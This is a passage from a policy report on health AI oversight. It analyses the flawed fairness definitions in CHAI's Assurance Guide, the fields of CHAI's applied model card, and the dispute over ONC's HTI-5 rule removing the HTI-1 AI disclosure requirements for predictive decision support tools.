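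The three conditions closely match those in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a 2018 paper by Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues, which is reference 26 in the Guide. But in the paper, calibration means that outcomes are independent of protected characteristics "conditional on risk estimates". For example, among people to whom the tool gives a 30% risk of an illness, about 30% in each group should turn out to have it. Without that qualification, the definition requires the illness to be equally common in every group, which software cannot bring about.

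CHAI repeats the faulty version in its advice for stage 4, and it wrote in a slide summary that outcomes should not depend on race or gender. The Guide's glossary, however, has the standard meaning, that predicted probabilities match what happens. For many of its recommended steps, CHAI cites a more practical source, reference 27, which is a bias checklist that H. E. Wang and colleagues tried out on hospital readmission models.

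CHAI also seems to have missed the point of reference 26, in which Corbett-Davies and Goel set out the three definitions to criticize them. They argued that insisting on parity or anti-classification can hurt the groups these rules are supposed to protect, and that calibration alone does not guarantee fair decisions.

The conditions conflict even when calibration is defined correctly. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might have illness rates of 20% and 10%. The tool flags 80% of the ill people in each group, and half of its alerts are correct in both groups, which is a simple form of calibration for a tool with only yes-or-no outputs.

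| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 200 | 100 |
| Ill people the tool catches | 160 | 80 |
| False alarms | 160 | 80 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 50% | 50% |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 160 of 800 (20%) | 80 of 900 (8.9%) |

A healthy person in group A is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as one in group B. The hospital could remove the difference by letting group B's false alarm rate rise to 20%. Group B would then have 180 false alarms and 80 correct ones, so only 31% of its alerts would be right, and a nurse would have reason to take them less seriously.

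Better engineering can shrink the problem but not remove it. If s is the share of ill people the tool catches, v the share of its alerts that are right, and r the illness rate, then:

false alarm rate = s × (1 − v)/v × r/(1 − r)

When s and v are the same in both groups but r differs, the false alarm rates must differ too, unless the tool never raises a false alarm or never catches anyone.

Anti-classification can make predictions worse. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, so a risk model that could not use sex, directly or indirectly, would be miscalibrated for both groups, underestimating the risk for women and overestimating it for men.

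CHAI's practical advice on fairness is better than its definition. At stage 3, it allows a tool to use protected characteristics if there is a clinical justification and the team measures their effect. At stage 4, it tells teams to choose parity measures based on whom the errors would harm and how badly. The planning checklist has each team write its own definition of fairness, and gives equal false positive and false negative rates as one example of a criterion.

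A hospital could use this advice to reach a defensible answer. With the asthma tool, a wrong "high" rating may lead to an unnecessary test, while a wrong "low" one may leave a child without urgent treatment, so it would make sense to put equal detection first and accept some difference in false alarms. But neither the definition nor the advice for the six stages includes a warning that the conditions can conflict. A careful team might reject a good tool for failing a test it could not have passed, and a vendor could report whichever measure made its product look fairest.

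### Acknowledged gaps and the Joint Commission's guidance

CHAI listed some of the draft's gaps before AcademyHealth and other organizations sent their comment letters. Besides noting the overlap with regulation, it said later versions would state more clearly who is responsible for each step and would separate tools a hospital builds from those it buys. The lack of a distinction between built and bought tools matters most to small hospitals, which mostly buy, because much of the advice on design and engineering concerns decisions that a vendor made long before the hospital saw the product.

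In September 2025, CHAI and the Joint Commission published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI. The Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals, so it has much more influence over them than CHAI does. The guidance has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, ongoing monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. All seven have counterparts in the Guide, but the joint guidance shifts the emphasis from the individual tool to the organization using it. This suits hospitals that buy most of their AI, because they can set up monitoring and training without knowing how a vendor built its model.

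The guidance is voluntary. The two organizations planned to follow it with playbooks and then a voluntary certification. Certification would require deciding what counts as a pass, which CHAI avoided doing in the checklists.

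## The applied model card and the federal disclosure rule

A hospital filling in one of CHAI's checklists for a product it wants to buy needs many of the answers from the vendor, and the applied model card is a standard form for supplying them. CHAI issued the first draft in November 2024, weeks before a federal rule with a similar purpose took effect, and designed the card partly to help developers comply with that rule. The government is now withdrawing the rule's AI requirements, so a hospital that wants the same information will have to ask for it.

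### What HTI-1 required

ONC's HTI-1 rule has covered "predictive decision support interventions" since 1 January 2025. The term means any technology that supports a decision by learning relationships from training data and producing a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A sepsis alert built by machine learning counts, but an alarm that goes off whenever a patient's temperature passes 39°C does not.

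The disclosure rule applies to companies that develop certified health record software, and only for the predictive tools they supply with it. If a hospital buys a sepsis alert from another firm and connects it to its records, the record software company does not have to describe the alert. The hospital does not have to read any of the disclosures.

The rule lists 31 source attributes, which are facts the software must make available to users about each tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes them: who built the tool and who paid for it, what it is for and which patients it suits, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain it. Most are descriptions, but some are numbers, including results on data from outside the source used for training. If no outside test exists, the software must show that the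 information is missing. This requirement is modest, but a buyer would want to know whether a tool had been tested on outside data, since few of the COVID-19 models in the reviews CHAI cited had been.

Developers also have to analyze and reduce each tool's risks in eight areas: validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. The list is close to NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI. Developers must publish a summary of how they manage these risks and keep it up to date. ONC set no minimum score, so a tool with poor results can comply as long as the developer discloses them.

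ONC initially promoted the disclosures. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) told doctors and nurses to ask their managers and software companies to "show me the source attributes!" A year later, ONC proposed abolishing the disclosures.

### The card's fields

CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template* (2024) begins with the product's name, developer, version, release stage and regulatory approval, and a contact for reporting problems. The next section, "Uses and Directions", would describe which patients the sepsis alert covers, how the alert fits into the nurses' work and where the hospital should not use it, perhaps in intensive care. "Warnings" has fields for known risks, known biases and the level of clinical risk.

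The card's longest part, "Trust Ingredients", describes how the system works and what the developer built it from. Three boxes for key metrics follow, one each for usefulness, fairness and safety. In each box, the developer gives the metric's goal, the result and what it means, the type of test, the test data and a justification of the method. CHAI covers its other two principles, transparency and security, with descriptions instead of numbers.

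| Field on CHAI's card | Closest source attributes in HTI-1 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Developer; funding source | Developer's name and contact details; funding source | Almost none |
| Intended use, users and patients | The same, plus the tool's intended role in the decision | CHAI adds the workflow |
| Development data characterization | Who was included and excluded; how well the data represents different groups; its relevance to the place of use | One open field in place of several specific ones |
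| Fairness metric | Fairness on data from the training source, and separately on outside data | The developer chooses the measure and the test |
| Ongoing maintenance | How often the developer checks validity and fairness, and how often it updates the tool | One open field |
| Foundation models, security accreditations, reimbursement, patient consent | None | CHAI's additions |

CHAI's additions are useful. A hospital buying a note-writing assistant should know which company's language model it runs on, because a change to that model can alter the product overnight. The open fields are a weakness, since a developer could describe its training data as "records from three large US hospitals" and say nothing about the patients in them.

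The template also has no specific field for whether a tool uses race, sex or age as an input, which HTI-1 requires developers to disclose. A developer could report this under input data or known biases, but could also omit it without leaving a field blank.

CHAI's completed example is a card for BriefCase-Triage, a product from the imaging AI company Aidoc. The software looks for signs of bleeding inside the skull on CT scans and alerts radiologists to suspicious scans so they can read those first. The card's directions and warnings matter a great deal because the software is meant to prioritize scans, and a radiologist who treated the absence of a flag as an all-clear would be misusing it.

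The usefulness box is harder to fill in well. A vendor could honestly enter either the share of bleeds the software catches, which is an obvious metric, or the time it saves, which is how it benefits patients. If a hospital's radiologists already read every urgent head scan within 10 minutes, a perfect flag can save at most 10 minutes. A less accurate flag could help much more at a hospital with a two-hour backlog overnight. A hospital needs both figures, along with its own reading times, which a vendor can't put on the card.

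HTI-1 is aimed at makers of certified health record software, so it would not normally require an imaging company like Aidoc to disclose anything. Such companies can choose to complete CHAI's model card.

### Backers and the registry

By March 2025 CHAI had moved from public comment to promoting the card, and had released an open-source version. The November draft's license had barred commercial use and sharing altered copies, which was awkward because companies were meant to use the card in sales. In CHAI's *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* (2025), 36 organizations backed the card's rapid adoption. Twelve were health systems, including Stanford Medicine; 19 were suppliers; and five were other supporters, such as the American Heart Association.

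Later accounts have exaggerated this. The California Department of Justice (2026) wrote that CHAI had deployed the cards in 36 health systems. It tripled the number of health systems and reported a statement of support as actual use.

CHAI announced a public registry of completed cards at the same time. Avanade, a technology consultancy, supplied the software, and Duke was the first health system to join. The registry was supposed to let hospitals compare the cards of products in one field side by side and give vendors access to possible customers. On the registry site, CHAI's *Applied Model Card* page still lists 36 backers, though one supplier has replaced another, and still describes the card as a "current draft release" that helps developers meet HTI-1. Anyone can read the published cards. The number of backers is a poor guide to uptake, because a health system can support the idea without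 requiring any vendor to provide a card.

### How far the food label comparison goes

The comparison with food labels is older than CHAI's card. Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label in 2020, using a sepsis model as the example, and ONC cited their work in HTI-1. CHAI's headings "Uses and Directions" and "Warnings" follow Duke's. The Duke label was for clinicians, whereas CHAI presents its card mainly as a purchasing aid. Elisabeth Garwood, a radiologist at UMass Memorial Health, said in CHAI's announcement that the card would help people "from radiologists to legal teams" compare products.

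AI developers fill in their own model cards, just as food companies write their own nutrition labels. But the FDA fixes which nutrients a food label must list and in what units, and it can test the food. If a product has over 20% more calories than the label states, the FDA can treat it as mislabeled. CHAI's card has no fixed list of measures, and CHAI's instructions for publishing a card describe an online form but no test of the figures entered in it. Buyers can compare the card for an FDA-cleared product with the agency's public summary, but they have nothing similar to check for most administrative software.

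A false entry could still have legal consequences. California's letter cites a 2024 settlement between Texas and a health AI company accused of making false claims about its products. However, a state can act only after someone notices the problem, and a developer that leaves an unflattering result off a voluntary card may not have made a false claim.

The performance of an AI tool also depends on the patients, whereas a food's calories stay the same whoever eats it. Suppose the hospital from the earlier sepsis example, where 8% of patients have the condition, is comparing two alerts. Alert A is the one from that example. Its card lists the 10% false alarm rate, and about 41% of its alerts would be right at this hospital. Alert B also catches 80% of cases, but it looks better because, according to its card, 50% of its alerts were right.

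But the developer of alert B tested it where 15% of patients had sepsis. Out of 1,000 patients there, it caught 120 of the 150 with sepsis and raised 120 false alarms among the other 850, a false alarm rate of about 14%. At the hospital buying the alert, the same detection and false alarm rates would give 64 correct alerts and 130 false ones per 1,000 patients. Only 33% of alert B's alerts would be correct there, so alert A is better for that hospital.

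The buyer can work this out only if card B gives the share of test patients who had sepsis. A developer might include that under "Testing Data Description", but the template does not specifically call for it. CHAI could fix much of the problem by requiring a few specific measures for each common type of product, as food regulators did with fat and salt. Competing vendors would have to agree on the measures, and some would probably look worse as a result.

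Even so, a buyer can spot a bad tool from a card with no good numbers. California's letter describes a well-known algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. It used past healthcare spending as a stand-in for medical need, and because Black patients tended to have lower costs for the same level of illness, it underestimated how sick they were. On CHAI's card, the developer would have had to list predicted cost under "Outcome(s) and output(s)". An attentive buyer could have asked why a tool for finding sick patients predicted costs, though a busy committee might not have.

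### The case for and against HTI-5

ONC's HTI-5 proposal, published on 29 December 2025, would have removed 34 of the 60 criteria for certifying health record software and revised seven, including the one for decision support. In February 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent a letter that sets out and disputes ONC's four reasons for dropping the AI disclosures.

ONC's main reason was that most clinicians lacked the time or training to use the information. It said there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever looked at a source attribute, and no research showing that the disclosures had helped healthcare organizations evaluate or use AI. ONC also argued that the rule was unfair to makers of certified software, because their competitors elsewhere in health AI did not have to comply, and that removing it would encourage innovation.

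Bonta replied that providers wanted the information. The attorney general's office had been asking California hospitals about their algorithms since August 2022, and many said they relied on the vendor's judgment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally could not see how vendors had built their models. Bonta also cited a March 2025 CHAI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated AI transparency as important.

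The hospital inquiry is much better evidence than the survey, because it concerns what hospitals did. CHAI surveyed its own members, and people can call transparency important without acting on it. But the inquiry shows only a need for information, not that a card meets it. ONC could fairly point out the missing evidence, though the duty had then been in force for less than a year, which is a short time in which to study hospital purchasing. A fair test would give several purchasing committees the same set of products, provide cards to only some of the committees, and see whether those committees turned down more of the bad products.

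ONC is probably right about busy clinicians, but that is a weak argument against disclosure. The committee that chooses a sepsis alert needs to know who funded it, even if the nurse using it doesn't. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments on this part of the proposal opposed it, and some commenters explained that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee AI. CHAI had said much the same when it announced its card, which it offered as a replacement for the technical papers and marketing presentations that AI committees had to sort through.

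The complaint about unfairness is stronger. If a hospital buys two similar tools, one from its health record company and one from a startup, only the health record company has to disclose anything about its tool. Bonta answered that nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use certified software, so ONC's standards influence the whole market. That is a good reason to have rules for certified software, but it doesn't make the unequal treatment fair. Extending the duty to everyone could equally have been the remedy, although ONC's certification program has no power over companies that stay out of it.

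ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026 and dropped much of the wider proposal. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, counts 14 criteria removed, seven revised and 39 unchanged. The final rule still removes source attributes and risk management duties for predictive tools. The $1.55 billion in the title is the present value of saving about $108 million a year forever. It covers the whole rule, so it is a poor guide to what the AI disclosures cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the makers of health record software, broadly welcomed the rule but did not mention the AI disclosures.

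The HTI-1 duty still binds developers in early December 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* report gives 28 December 2026 as the effective date for most of the rule. Three of its amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, but Nonalgorithmic gives the December date for the AI provisions, which fits the timing in ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*.

In the final rule, ONC also argued that the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare should deal with the safety of algorithms. Of the two, only the discrimination rule covers the many decision support tools that the FDA does not review, and it does not prohibit a sepsis alert that performs equally badly for all patients. The rule also requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs. Hospitals will still have to do this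 after 28 December, but health record companies will no longer have to give them that information.

### Buying AI without the rule

A hospital can still get the information by making it a condition of purchase. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing all 31 attributes into the contract and asking for them again with every update to the model. CHAI's card makes this easier, because the hospital does not have to write its own form and the vendor does not have to fill out a different one for each customer. The hospital can also use the contract to fill some of the card's gaps by naming the metrics, requiring a test on outside data and asking directly about race, sex and age.

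Voluntary disclosure is a problem for hospitals with little bargaining power. A vendor that wants Kaiser Permanente's business will fill in whatever Kaiser asks for. A rural hospital with 25 beds may have only one realistic choice of record software and no lawyer who specializes in AI contracts. HTI-1 entitled both to the same facts about the tools in their certified software. With a voluntary card, the small hospital mostly depends on what vendors have already published for larger customers, and vendors with good results have more reason to publish.

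No model card, voluntary or compulsory, can include information that exists only once a tool is in use. Medicare is running a pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit cover the first three months. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. A developer could not have put those figures on a card before the launch. A hospital can collect similar figures by recording how often its staff override a tool, and it will need them to tell whether the claims on the vendor's card are true on its own wards.
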